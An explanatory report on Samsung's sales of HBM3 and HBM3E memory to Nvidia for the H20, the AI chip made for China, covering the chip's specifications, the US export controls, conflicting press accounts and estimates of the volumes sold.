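# Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E sales to Nvidia for the H20, the AI chip made for China

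## The H20, its memory and the rules on selling it to China

According to press reports, South Korea's Samsung Electronics began supplying memory in 2024 to Nvidia, the dominant US designer of AI chips, for the H20, a processor made for customers in China. Nvidia cut the H20's computing power to stay within US export rules. The memory was HBM3, the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by some accounts also HBM3E, the faster fifth generation. Neither company has published a figure for these sales, and journalists citing unnamed sources disagree on whether and when the HBM3E shipped.

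### What HBM does

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. Its makers stack the memory chips, and the stacks sit beside the processor inside one package. The short distance makes a very wide connection practical. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory layout, models an HBM3E stack with 1,024 data pins carrying 6.4 gigabits a second each, or about 0.8 terabytes a second (TB/s) in total.

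An AI chip needs that speed most when it generates text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), the chip reads the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and a cache of the conversation so far. If the weights fill 70 GB, a chip with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s can read them at most 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Serving many users together raises total output, because one pass through the weights then yields a token for each of them, but every user also adds a cache to read. When the chip processes a prompt, it handles many tokens in parallel, and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

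Nvidia's H100 and H200 have identical computing power but different memory. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM3 at 3.35 TB/s. The H200, which Nvidia introduced as the first GPU with HBM3E, has 141 GB of this newer memory at 4.8 TB/s. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the change as an upgrade specifically for text generation. Part of the gain comes from the H200 having six working memory stacks instead of the H100's five.

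A stack's height is independent of its memory generation. An 8-high stack contains eight memory chips and a 12-high stack contains twelve, so with the same chips, the taller stack holds 50% more data in the same area. Its bandwidth is roughly the same because both stacks have the same number of pins.

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In July 2024, Potkin and Yang of Reuters reported in *Nvidia clears Samsung's HBM3 chips for use in China-market processor, sources say* that SK hynix was Nvidia's main supplier and had been delivering HBM3 since June 2022. HBM3 was in short supply, and SK hynix planned to make less of it as it moved to HBM3E, so Nvidia had a reason to want Samsung as a second source. *HBM Is Not All You Need* estimates that HBM3E costs roughly $15 per gigabyte and that HBM makes up 35% to 45% of the manufacturing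 cost of an AI processor.

### Qualification

A supplier's memory has to pass Nvidia's tests, a process called qualification, before it goes into an Nvidia processor. Outsiders know about the tests largely through leaks. Potkin and Yang wrote that Samsung had been trying to pass with both HBM3 and HBM3E since 2023 and had struggled with heat and power consumption. Samsung has denied failing for those reasons.

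Heat and power are plausible obstacles. An HBM stack shares a package with a processor that may draw hundreds of watts (700 for the H100), and it has to run at its rated speed there without errors. A stack that works beside a slower, cooler processor could fail beside a faster one, which probably explains why Nvidia approves a particular memory product for a particular processor. The approval that Reuters reported in July 2024 covered HBM3 in the H20, and Reuters' sources did not know whether Nvidia's other processors would require more tests.

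Approval makes a supplier eligible to sell, but Nvidia must still decide how much to buy and from whom, and the supplier must make and deliver the stacks. A report that Samsung "passed" is therefore weak evidence of sales, and a forecast of first deliveries is only slightly better evidence.

### The chip

Nvidia made the H20 by removing most of the H100's computing power, but gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a study of running a large DeepSeek-style model on 16 H20s, gives the datasheet figures for both chips. The H200 is included for comparison.

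| | H100 | H20, 96 GB version | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB HBM3 | 96 GB HBM3 | 141 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth. How much the lost arithmetic matters depends on the job. The H100 can do about 590 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the H20 about 74 (operations per second divided by bytes per second). Liu calculates that generating text for 64 requests at once needs only about 11. An H20 using 80% of its memory bandwidth for this job would use 12% of its arithmetic capacity. By the same formula, an H100 would use about 1.5%, so most of the arithmetic capacity Nvidia removed would have gone unused.

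In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, the chip analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) put the H20 at over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, and the lead can hold only where memory is the bottleneck. The H20 is much weaker at training and at reading long prompts. The bandwidth on the datasheet is also a maximum, and a simple copying test on the cluster that Liu studied reached 81% of it.

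The H20 appears to have six memory stacks. The H100's five stacks each hold 16 GB and deliver 0.67 TB/s, so six of the same kind would give the H20's 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s. The closely related H200 also has six stacks in the configuration that *TileLens* models.

### Two memory versions

A second version of the H20 exists. Nvidia's documentation for its GPU-sharing software lists an "H20 SXM5 96GB" and an "H20 SXM5 141GB", but does not give the memory type of either. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) specifies HBM3 for the smaller version, as does Reuters. The evidence that the larger version uses HBM3E is circumstantial but strong. It has the same 141 GB capacity as the H200, just under the 144 GB that six 24 GB stacks would hold.

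By April 2025, the Korean newspaper Sedaily was also reporting that the H20 used 8-high HBM3E, mostly from SK hynix, according to a press summary by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, *U.S. Halts NVIDIA H20 Export Curbs* (2025). That July, TrendForce forecast in *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market* that renewed H20 sales would raise demand for HBM3E in particular.

The date of the change is less certain. An earlier edition of Nvidia's *AI Enterprise Documentation* lists only the 96 GB model, so the 141 GB model came later. Reuters still described the H20 as using HBM3 in July 2024, and the Korean press described it as using HBM3E by April 2025. The newspaper Business Korea reported that some HBM3E was delivered for the H20 in 2024, which would put the switch in the second half of that year. But that report is about Samsung's shipments, which are disputed, so it is weak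 evidence for a launch date.

### The 2023 limits on chips

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to make a chip it could legally sell in China. According to Fierce Electronics, the US government barred sales of the H100 and the older A100 to China in 2022, and Nvidia responded with the H800 and A800. The 2022 rule included a limit on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed those links to meet it. The H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

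In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, dropped link speed as a criterion, effective 16 November. The replacement criteria, according to analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, are a chip's total processing performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Performance density is that total divided by the processor's area in square millimeters.

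For data-center chips the rule set two tiers. The upper tier, as a legal summary on Mondaq sets it out, takes in any chip with a total of 4,800 or more, and any chip with 1,600 or more whose density is at least 5.92. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily gives the lower tier:

- a total from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a total of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

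The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. The H100's total is 15,832. Dividing the H20's total by the H100's 814 square millimeters of silicon gives a density of 2.9, the figure TweakTown reported, which is just under the limit of 3.2. Patel and colleagues concluded within weeks of the rule that Nvidia had designed the chip right up to both limits, and these figures support that conclusion.

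None of these thresholds applies to memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 as much bandwidth as it liked. Because the rules limited the chip's arithmetic performance, good memory became its main selling point. Deliveries began in early 2024. According to Potkin and Yang, sales were weak at first but were growing rapidly by July.

### The December 2024 controls on memory

Until December 2024, the chip rules did not cover HBM sold by itself. A Chinese company could buy stacks from abroad and package them with an AI processor it had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December and required compliance on HBM from 31 December. The bureau said it acted because China's own advanced chips depend on imported HBM.

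The rule controls HBM stacks with a "memory bandwidth density", or bandwidth divided by area, above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The agency noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. It chose density over bandwidth alone so that designers could not avoid the controls by using more, smaller stacks.

Samsung and SK hynix are Korean companies, but the US rule reaches them through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), HBM stacks made outside the United States now fall under the regulations if they meet that rule's criteria. Exporters need a license to ship such HBM to China, or to a company headquartered in China that operates in any other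 country. The agency presumes denial for Chinese companies and approval for the operations in China of companies headquartered elsewhere, except in a short list of countries of concern.

The rule has an exception for HBM sent to packaging sites, even in China, if the designer of the finished chip buys the memory directly and the parties account for every stack. If the number of stacks returned differs from the number sent by more than 1%, the exporter must stop and investigate. But the exception covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack delivering 0.8 TB/s would have to cover about 250 square millimeters to qualify. Real stacks are far smaller, so the exception did not allow companies to sell loose HBM3E in China.

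The new control excludes co-packaged HBM, meaning HBM already mounted in one package with a processor, as long as processing is the package's dominant function. Attaching a stack to a simple interface chip does not qualify. The finished product is then controlled only if it meets the 2023 chip thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that the existing controls on the larger product were sufficient. But the chip thresholds do not measure memory, so six stacks of advanced HBM could enter China inside an H20 without counting toward any limit.

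The rules for the same Samsung stack therefore depended on how it was sold. Samsung needed a license to sell it on its own to a Chinese chip designer, and the US government would presumably refuse one. If Samsung sold it to Nvidia, the stack went to Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC mounts HBM beside Nvidia's processors, and it could then go to China as part of a permitted chip. Korean press reports summarized by TrendForce described packaged HBM in US-made chips as the exception to the ban, and treated any easing of policy on the H20 as good news for Korean memory makers. Samsung had particular reason to care because, according to Business Korea, it had been selling significant volumes of HBM3 and older types in China. The H20 remained a lawful route for that memory until April 2025, when the US government began to require a license for the chip itself.

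## What press reports say Samsung supplied

Almost all public information about which Samsung memory went into the H20 comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources. Nvidia usually declined to comment, and Samsung usually said testing was going to plan. The reports are fairly consistent about HBM3 but inconsistent about HBM3E.

### HBM3

In late May 2024, three people briefed on the matter told Reuters that neither Samsung's HBM3 nor its HBM3E had passed Nvidia's tests, because of problems with heat and power consumption. Samsung officials had briefed two of the three, according to Reuters' *Samsung's HBM chips failing Nvidia tests due to heat, power problems* (2024). Two of the people said the results of a failed test of 8-high and 12-high HBM3E had come in April.

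Samsung first replied that HBM is a customized product that needs optimizing with each customer. After publication, it added that reports of failure over heat and power were "not true" and that tests were proceeding smoothly. Samsung thus rejected the stated cause but did not claim that either product had passed. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung "HBM Supply Test Progressing Smoothly"* called such an official rebuttal unusual for the company and added that the head of Samsung's HBM task force had recently flown to the United States after an urgent call from Nvidia. Samsung was already supplying AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, so its difficulty was with Nvidia's requirements in particular.

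On 24 July, Potkin and Yang reported that Nvidia had approved Samsung's HBM3, but only for the H20, again citing three people briefed on the matter. Two of them said deliveries could start as early as August, and two said SK hynix planned to make less HBM3. All three said Samsung's HBM3E had still not met Nvidia's standards.

Both companies declined to comment to Reuters. A Samsung official told a Korean newspaper only that "efforts are underway with partner companies to supply HBM chips", according to The Korea Times' *Samsung's possible HBM supply for NVIDIA draws mixed outlook* (2024). Samsung's shares fell 2.26% that day, which the paper attributed to investors having hoped for news that HBM3E had passed. According to the same article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in July that Samsung had not failed any qualification test. His remark fits Reuters' account of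 the April results only if Nvidia does not count an unsuccessful round as a failure.

Reuters reported that Nvidia had cleared Samsung's HBM3 for the first time. The Korea Times described the H20 approval as the first case of Samsung supplying any HBM to Nvidia, which is too broad. Huang told reporters in January 2025 that Samsung had developed the first HBM Nvidia ever used, according to a press summary by TrendForce (2025).

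### HBM3E

On 7 August 2024, two weeks after the HBM3 story, Reuters cited three sources who said Samsung's 8-high HBM3E had passed Nvidia's tests but the 12-high had not. The companies had not yet signed a supply deal, but the sources expected one soon, with deliveries starting by the fourth quarter. They also said Samsung had reworked the design to fix the heat and power problems. Reuters' *Samsung's 8-layer HBM3E chips clear Nvidia's tests for use in AI processors* does not specify which processors the approval covered.

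Nvidia declined to comment. Samsung said testing was proceeding as planned. The Asia Business Daily's *'Top Priority' HBM3E 8-Hi Passes NVIDIA Quality Verification* treated this as a denial that the 8-high HBM3E had passed, since it implied that testing was not finished. On its second-quarter earnings call, Samsung had said that customers, which it did not name, were evaluating the 8-high product and that it expected supply to be in full swing during the third quarter.

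On 3 September TrendForce went further than Reuters, stating that Samsung had completed certification and begun shipping 8-high HBM3E for the full-strength H200, and that certification for Blackwell, the next generation, was "progressing smoothly". The Asia Business Daily's *TrendForce "Samsung Electronics Begins Supplying HBM3E 8-Stack to Nvidia"* carried the statement without giving TrendForce's source. Later press coverage was much more pessimistic. According to TweakTown's *Samsung HBM3E memory supply to NVIDIA is 'realistically impossible'* (2024), neither Samsung's 8-high nor its 12-high HBM3E had passed, and Samsung would not supply Nvidia with HBM3E that year.

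In a rare on-the-record statement at the CES trade show in January 2025, Huang said that Samsung had to develop a "new design" to qualify its HBM3E, according to a Korea JoongAng Daily report cited by TrendForce. He added that Samsung could do it and was working very fast.

On 31 January, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had approved Samsung's 8-high HBM3E in December 2024 for use in Nvidia's less powerful chips for China. Investing.com summarized the story in *Nvidia approves Samsung’s advanced AI memory chips* (2025). TweakTown's *Samsung has received approval to supply NVIDIA with HBM3E* quotes Bloomberg's description of its sources as "people who asked not to be named as the information is private". Techzine's *Samsung may finally supply Nvidia HBM3E memory chips* adds, also from Bloomberg, that Samsung had developed a completely new design on Nvidia's advice. None of these summaries includes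 a response from Nvidia or Samsung.

Stack height cannot fully explain why Nvidia, on Bloomberg's account, accepted Samsung's 8-high HBM3E only for China. Investing.com explained the restriction partly by height, since SK hynix's 12-high memory was going into Blackwell. But TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart, examined a Blackwell B200 and found eight HBM3E stacks from SK hynix, each with eight memory dies. Nvidia was therefore using 8-high HBM3E in one of its best chips too. Something about Samsung's product in particular must have held it back, and the obvious guess is heat or power.

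Samsung said on an earnings call the day of the Bloomberg story that it had expanded HBM3E supply to "GPU vendors" and data center customers, and that an enhanced HBM3E would reach major customers by the end of March, according to TrendForce (2025). "GPU vendors" could include Nvidia, but it could equally mean AMD and others.

The claim that Samsung supplied HBM3E for the H20 comes from April 2025 reports in two Korean newspapers, Sedaily (the Seoul Economic Daily) and Business Korea, which TrendForce summarized in English on 11 April. According to the summary, both reported that Samsung supplied the memory in 2024 and had recently paused. Business Korea attributed the pause to "regulatory concerns" and said Samsung was working to requalify. Sedaily named SK hynix as the main supplier of the chip's 8-high HBM3E. Sedaily had earlier reported that Samsung aimed to start mass supply of a revamped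 8-high product in April. The summary does not describe the newspapers' sources or give any company's response.

The regulatory explanation is odd. The US controls of December 2024 did not restrict HBM already mounted in a permitted chip, and a supplier would not normally have to repeat a customer's technical tests after a pause for legal reasons, though it would for a new design. Samsung may still have worried about regulation, because the US government had been preparing restrictions on the H20 itself for months.

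At the end of April, Samsung said it had finished sending samples of its improved HBM3E to major customers. The Korean press expected Nvidia to approve it in June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Targets Custom HBM4 Sales Next Year* (2025). But in June, Business Post cited securities analysts as saying that the 12-high version had failed Nvidia's validation for the third time and was due to be retested in September, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025).

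### The opposing account

Most coverage in the summer of 2025 did not name Samsung as a supplier of the H20's HBM3E. In *US chip thaw boosts outlook for Samsung, SK hynix*, Jo (2025) wrote on 16 July that the chip used both HBM3 and HBM3E, that Samsung had reportedly supplied the HBM3 since 2024, and that Samsung's HBM3E had yet to pass Nvidia's tests. Later that month, ZDNet Korea reported that Nvidia had switched the H20 from HBM3 to 8-high HBM3E early in 2025 and had asked SK hynix and Micron for additional supply. That account, which appears in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025), does not mention Samsung.

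*Samsung, SK Hynix eye HBM boost*, an August article by Fan and Wang in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, contradicts the April reports most directly. It describes Samsung as the primary supplier of HBM3 for the H20 and SK hynix as the supplier of HBM3E from early 2025, with Samsung's own HBM3E still awaiting certification. It gives no source beyond the phrase "is understood to be".

The Asia Business Daily gave another account on 29 August in *Jensen Huang 'Optimistic About China Exports'*. It reported that Nvidia had so far used Samsung's HBM3 in the H20 and was only considering HBM3E, for which SK hynix "could be newly designated" as supplier. But SK hynix had said on its 24 July earnings call that it was a key supplier of HBM for the H20 before the export restrictions, according to TrendForce, citing Business Post. SK hynix's statement deserves more weight than the newspaper's description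 of it as a possible new supplier, because the company was describing its own sales.

It is uncertain how Samsung and SK hynix split Nvidia's HBM3 orders. Digital Times, a Korean newspaper, reported in May 2025 that Nvidia was keeping its orders with both companies and that SK hynix had the larger share, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Might Consider Swap HBM for GDDR in Cut-Down H20 for China* (2025).

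| Point in dispute | One account | Conflicting account |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's approval of Samsung's HBM3E | Reuters: 8-high passed by August 2024. Bloomberg: 8-high approved in December 2024 for China chips | Jo, July 2025, and Fan and Wang, August 2025: HBM3E not yet approved, height not given |
| Samsung HBM3E in the H20 | Business Korea: supplied in 2024, then paused | Fan and Wang: Samsung supplied HBM3, SK hynix HBM3E |
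| The H20's change to HBM3E | ZDNet Korea: early 2025 | The Asia Business Daily: still under consideration in late August 2025 |
| Main supplier of the H20's HBM3 | Fan and Wang: Samsung | Digital Times: SK hynix |

### Possible reconciliations

Some of the reports may disagree because the two memory versions of the H20 had different suppliers, with Samsung's HBM3 in the 96 GB model and SK hynix's HBM3E in the 141 GB model. A journalist with a contact at either company would then have heard a true but incomplete account, and Jo's statement that the chip used both kinds of memory would be correct. This explanation doesn't settle whether Samsung supplied any of the HBM3E.

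Journalists may also have reported an approval as a shipment. Investing.com did so in a single article, which said the approved chips "will be used" in China products and, two paragraphs later, described the same chips as "being supplied". Business Korea's claim about the H20 could have come from Bloomberg's story in the same way.

The dates partly support this. If Nvidia approved the memory in December 2024, Samsung had at most a month to deliver any that year. That December, The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* quoted an analyst who still described the H20 as an HBM3 product. A small first delivery is possible, because memory has to arrive before the finished chip ships. Sustained supply during 2024 is unlikely unless Reuters' August date for the approval is correct.

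Unlike a confusion of approval with shipment, a change of design would explain why Samsung needed to requalify and why Jo and DIGITIMES wrote months later that its HBM3E had not been approved at all. On this reading, Nvidia approved an 8-high HBM3E for its China chips in December 2024. Samsung then replaced that product with the "enhanced" version it had announced in January, which had to be tested separately. Journalists who wrote in July and August that Samsung's HBM3E had not passed would have meant the new version, or the 12-high one that investors were watching by then.

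Samsung's statements about improved samples and Sedaily's report of a revamped 8-high product both fit this sequence. So does a later Sedaily report that Samsung had offered HBM3E for the H20 at 20% to 30% below SK hynix's price, while Nvidia insisted on checking its quality first. TweakTown's *Samsung offered HBM3E for NVIDIA H20 AI GPU at prices 20-30% lower* identifies the memory on offer as 12-high, but the Sedaily passages it quotes give no height for the H20 memory and mention the 12-high product's test separately.

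Press reports disagree about when the redesign happened, which complicates this explanation. Reuters' sources said Samsung had finished a rework before August 2024. Techzine's summary of Bloomberg's reporting placed a new design before the December approval, yet Huang was still asking for one in January. The Korea Economic Daily credited a third effort to Jun Young-hyun, who took over Samsung's chip division in May 2024. Jun ordered engineers to rework the DRAM chips inside the stack after meeting Nvidia's leadership in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025). Samsung may have redesigned the product three times, or journalists may have given different dates for one long effort.

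"Passed" is also ambiguous, because qualification has stages. TrendForce cites a report that the 12-high version cleared Nvidia's tests of the bare die in May 2025. It had further tests to pass, and the reported failure came a month later. Reuters's sources said in August 2024 that the 8-high version had passed, while Bloomberg's sources said Nvidia cleared it in December. They could have been describing an earlier and a later stage, in which case Samsung's statement in August that testing was continuing would also be accurate.

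It seems more likely than not that Nvidia approved some of Samsung's 8-high HBM3E for its China chips around December 2024. Deliveries for the H20 are much less certain, because the evidence is two newspaper reports, both known only through one summary.

The evidence that Samsung supplied HBM3 is stronger. No account contradicts the report that Nvidia approved it for the H20 in mid-2024, and those that discuss Samsung's role in the chip say it supplied HBM3. Besides Jo and DIGITIMES, Business Post wrote in July 2025 that Samsung had previously supplied HBM3 for the chip, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s China H20 Sales to Resume After U.S. Commitment* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia H20 Export to China Approved* described Samsung as supplying "some HBM3" for it that same month. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests, because several of them use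 "reportedly" and may be repeating Reuters' original three sources. Still, no report says that Nvidia withdrew the approval, and none identifies Samsung as the main supplier of the H20's HBM3E.

### The 12-high approval of September 2025

On 19 September 2025, Korean media reported that Samsung's 12-high HBM3E had passed Nvidia's tests, about 19 months after Samsung developed it. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, requires this memory. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification* attributed the news to the semiconductor industry and described Samsung as Nvidia's third HBM3E supplier, after SK hynix and Micron. Samsung said it could not confirm anything about customers. Tomás's *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips* reported that industry sources expected small volumes at first.

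This approval too was in dispute. Aju News reported that Samsung had only finished a second round of its own wafer tests and was still waiting for Nvidia's formal decision. According to TrendForce's summary, an industry insider compared those tests to a mock exam based on the real paper. *Nvidia might have finally approved Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E chips* (Shaik, 2025) had already relayed an apparently premature report of the same approval on 12 August. Samsung's next earnings call makes the September reports more believable. On 30 October the company said it was expanding mass-production sales of HBM3E and had moved all its older HBM products to it, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025). Samsung did not mention Nvidia in that statement.

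The reported 12-high approval came almost 14 months after the reported HBM3 approval. If Bloomberg reported the scope of the 8-high approval correctly, Nvidia could use Samsung's HBM3 or HBM3E only in its chips for China during that whole period.

TrendForce's September 2024 statement about the H200 would contradict that account if correct, because the H200 was a leading product sold well beyond China. Reuters' August 2024 report is compatible with TrendForce's statement because it named no processor. Press reports from later in 2024 that Samsung had still not qualified count against the statement, as does Huang's call in January 2025 for a new design. TrendForce also described Samsung's Blackwell certification as going smoothly, but it took at least another year. In September 2025, the Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung was supplying HBM3E to AMD and the US chip designer Broadcom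 while "repeatedly" failing at Nvidia. But that description also conflicts with the 8-high approval Bloomberg reported, so it isn't evidence against the H200 claim alone.

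## How much memory was sold

No company filing, press report or public market estimate appears to give a figure for the memory Samsung sold for the H20. The available numbers can only bound it. Samsung described its HBM business in general terms on its 2024 earnings calls. Nvidia and outside analysts have given figures for H20 sales, from which the total memory in the chips can be calculated. The H20 sales figures give tighter bounds, but using them still requires guessing Samsung's share of that memory.

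### Samsung's HBM growth in 2024

On its third-quarter call, on 31 October 2024, Samsung said total HBM sales had risen more than 70% from the previous quarter. HBM3E's share of HBM sales was in the "low and mid-10% range", according to Hwang in *Samsung’s memory business fares better in Q3; more HBM sales ahead*, and Samsung expected it to reach about 50% in the fourth quarter. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung "HBM3E Quality Test Key Phase Completed"* puts the third-quarter share in the mid-teens.

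"Sales" more likely means revenue than bits, the amount of memory shipped. In its press release that day, Samsung (2024) reported "significant revenue growth in HBM", without a percentage. When Samsung meant bits in January 2024, it referred to "bit sales volume", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "HBM Sales Volume Sets Record"*.

Samsung's HBM revenue in the fourth quarter was 1.9 times that of the third, which the company said was slightly below its expectations, The Korea Times (2025) reported. HBM3E sales overtook HBM3 sales, according to The Investor's *World’s top memory chipmaker falls behind runner-up SK hynix in chip earnings*. Samsung's press release (2025) mentions increased HBM sales but not the volume or any customer.

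These statements allow a rough split of Samsung's HBM revenue between HBM3E and older memory, mainly HBM3. If second-quarter revenue is set at 100, third-quarter revenue was at least 170, with about 25 from HBM3E and 145 from older memory. Fourth-quarter revenue was about 323, of which older memory brought in about 160 if HBM3E reached the forecast 50%. Revenue from older memory therefore grew by at least 45% in the third quarter, when Reuters' sources expected H20 deliveries to begin, and by only about 10% in the fourth.

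That pattern fits an August start, but Samsung had other reasons to sell more HBM3. In April 2024, three months before the reported H20 approval, it planned to more than triple the number of bits of HBM it shipped that year. Daum's *Samsung to more than triple HBM supply* reports that, according to Samsung, customers had already agreed to take the whole volume. Some of those agreements may have depended on Nvidia's approval, but a large increase was coming anyway.

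Samsung's HBM revenue likely came in part from AMD and China. Samsung's HBM3 had passed AMD's tests for the MI300 series by early 2024, and TrendForce expected Samsung to gain market share as AMD shipped more of those chips, according to TweakTown. Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM ahead of expected US controls, three people told Reuters, and one of them said China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), the version of that report in The Jakarta Post, covers memory sold directly to Chinese companies, not to Nvidia.

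The sales may have started before August. TweakTown also quotes TrendForce as saying that Samsung's HBM3 entered Nvidia's supply chain in late 2023, in "initially minor" amounts. Samsung said in January 2024 that "major GPU companies" had become HBM3 customers the previous quarter. Reuters, however, reported that Nvidia first cleared the memory in July 2024. That contradicts TrendForce but not Samsung, which could have meant AMD.

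### How many H20s Nvidia shipped

The usual figure for H20 shipments in 2024 is 1 million. It began as a July 2024 forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia would ship over 1 million H20s to China that year for more than $12 billion, according to TechNode's *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024). In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported almost the same numbers, this time as analysts' estimates of what Nvidia had shipped. They are so close that the later estimate may just repeat the forecast.

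Nvidia's revenue provides a partial check on the number of H20s sold. The research group Epoch AI attributes about 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware between February 2024 and April 2025 to the H20. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so at that share the H20 would have brought in about $13.3 billion. At Epoch AI's average price of $12,200, this is 1.1 million chips. Its price range of $10,000 to $15,000 gives 0.9 to 1.3 million. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its prices partly from the same press coverage.

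NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. All of it came before 9 April, when the US government imposed the license requirement (NVIDIA, *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). At Epoch AI's average 2025 price of $11,400 per chip, these sales amount to about 400,000 chips.

Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered far more, at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* in The Information. Priyanka.G's *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* (2025), a Reuters summary, attributes the figure to two people with direct knowledge of the transactions.

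Nvidia's accounts make the $16 billion order figure plausible. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, for a total of about $15.1 billion. The named buyers are also consistent with Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025), a brokerage report on China's AI chips, which found that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu accounted for over 80% of China's H20 demand in 2024. But $16 billion would buy about 1.4 million chips, and Nvidia had been paid for fewer than a third of that number when the license requirement arrived. Treating the orders as sales would therefore overestimate the memory sold more than threefold.

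Bernstein's estimate for 2025, which Fan and Wang give as about 1.5 million H20s for $23 billion, also can't be used as a count of chips sold. It was a forecast of what Nvidia could ship over the full year, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter after the license requirement, according to The Standard's *Potential US5b basket for Nvidia from H20 AI chips sale to China*. The forecast does show how uncertain the price is, because it implies more than $15,000 a chip. At that price, Nvidia's $4.6 billion would represent only about 300,000 chips.

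### From chips to memory

If an H20 has 96 GB of memory in six stacks of 16 GB, 100,000 chips need 600,000 stacks, or 9.6 million GB. The 1.5 million chips that Nvidia appears to have shipped between February 2024 and 9 April 2025 would therefore have held about 9 million stacks, or 144 million GB.

Samsung's memory cannot have been in all 1.1 million H20s that Nvidia shipped in the fiscal year if Nvidia first approved it in July 2024. In December 2024 the analyst Claus Aasholm put the H20's growth at 50% a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*. If that rate held all year, Nvidia shipped about 0.76 million of the chips from August onward, and 0.46 million from November onward. The November figure allows for packaging, testing and assembly, which delay the finished chip by perhaps three months.

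The growth rate is a weak point. *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales in China to Reach About USD12 Billion* (Qian, 2024) described SemiAnalysis's forecast as 1 million chips "in the next few months", which would put nearly all of them after July.

Samsung's share is even harder to estimate, because press accounts disagree about whether Samsung or SK hynix was the main HBM3 supplier, and they give no percentages. The table uses a Samsung share of 25% if the main supplier was SK hynix, 75% if it was Samsung, and 50% as a midpoint. All amounts are in millions of GB.

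| H20s that could contain Samsung's HBM3 | Memory in those chips | Samsung at 25% | Samsung at 50% | Samsung at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million, shipped November 2024 to January 2025 | 48 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.9 million, shipped November 2024 to 9 April 2025 | 86 | 22 | 43 | 65 |
| 1.2 million, shipped August 2024 to 9 April 2025 | 115 | 29 | 58 | 86 |
| 1.5 million, shipped February 2024 to 9 April 2025 | 144 | 36 | 72 | 108 |

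The second row is the most natural reading of the evidence, and its midpoint is 43 million GB, or 2.7 million stacks. The first row applies if Nvidia had moved the whole H20 line to SK hynix's HBM3E by the start of 2025, an extreme version of what ZDNet Korea reported. The last row is an upper limit that assumes Samsung had supplied HBM3 since the first H20s, which is consistent with TrendForce's account of late 2023.

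The result depends most on Samsung's share. Raising that share from 25% to 75% triples the result, while moving from the first row to the third multiplies it by 2.4. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 changes that year's chip count by a factor of 1.5.

The table leaves out two kinds of sales. The first is memory that Samsung may have delivered for H20s that Nvidia had not shipped by 9 April. The $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship that quarter would have held about 21 million GB, and if Samsung supplied half of that, its total would rise by about 10 million GB. The second is any Samsung HBM3E used in the H20, which would also add to the total.

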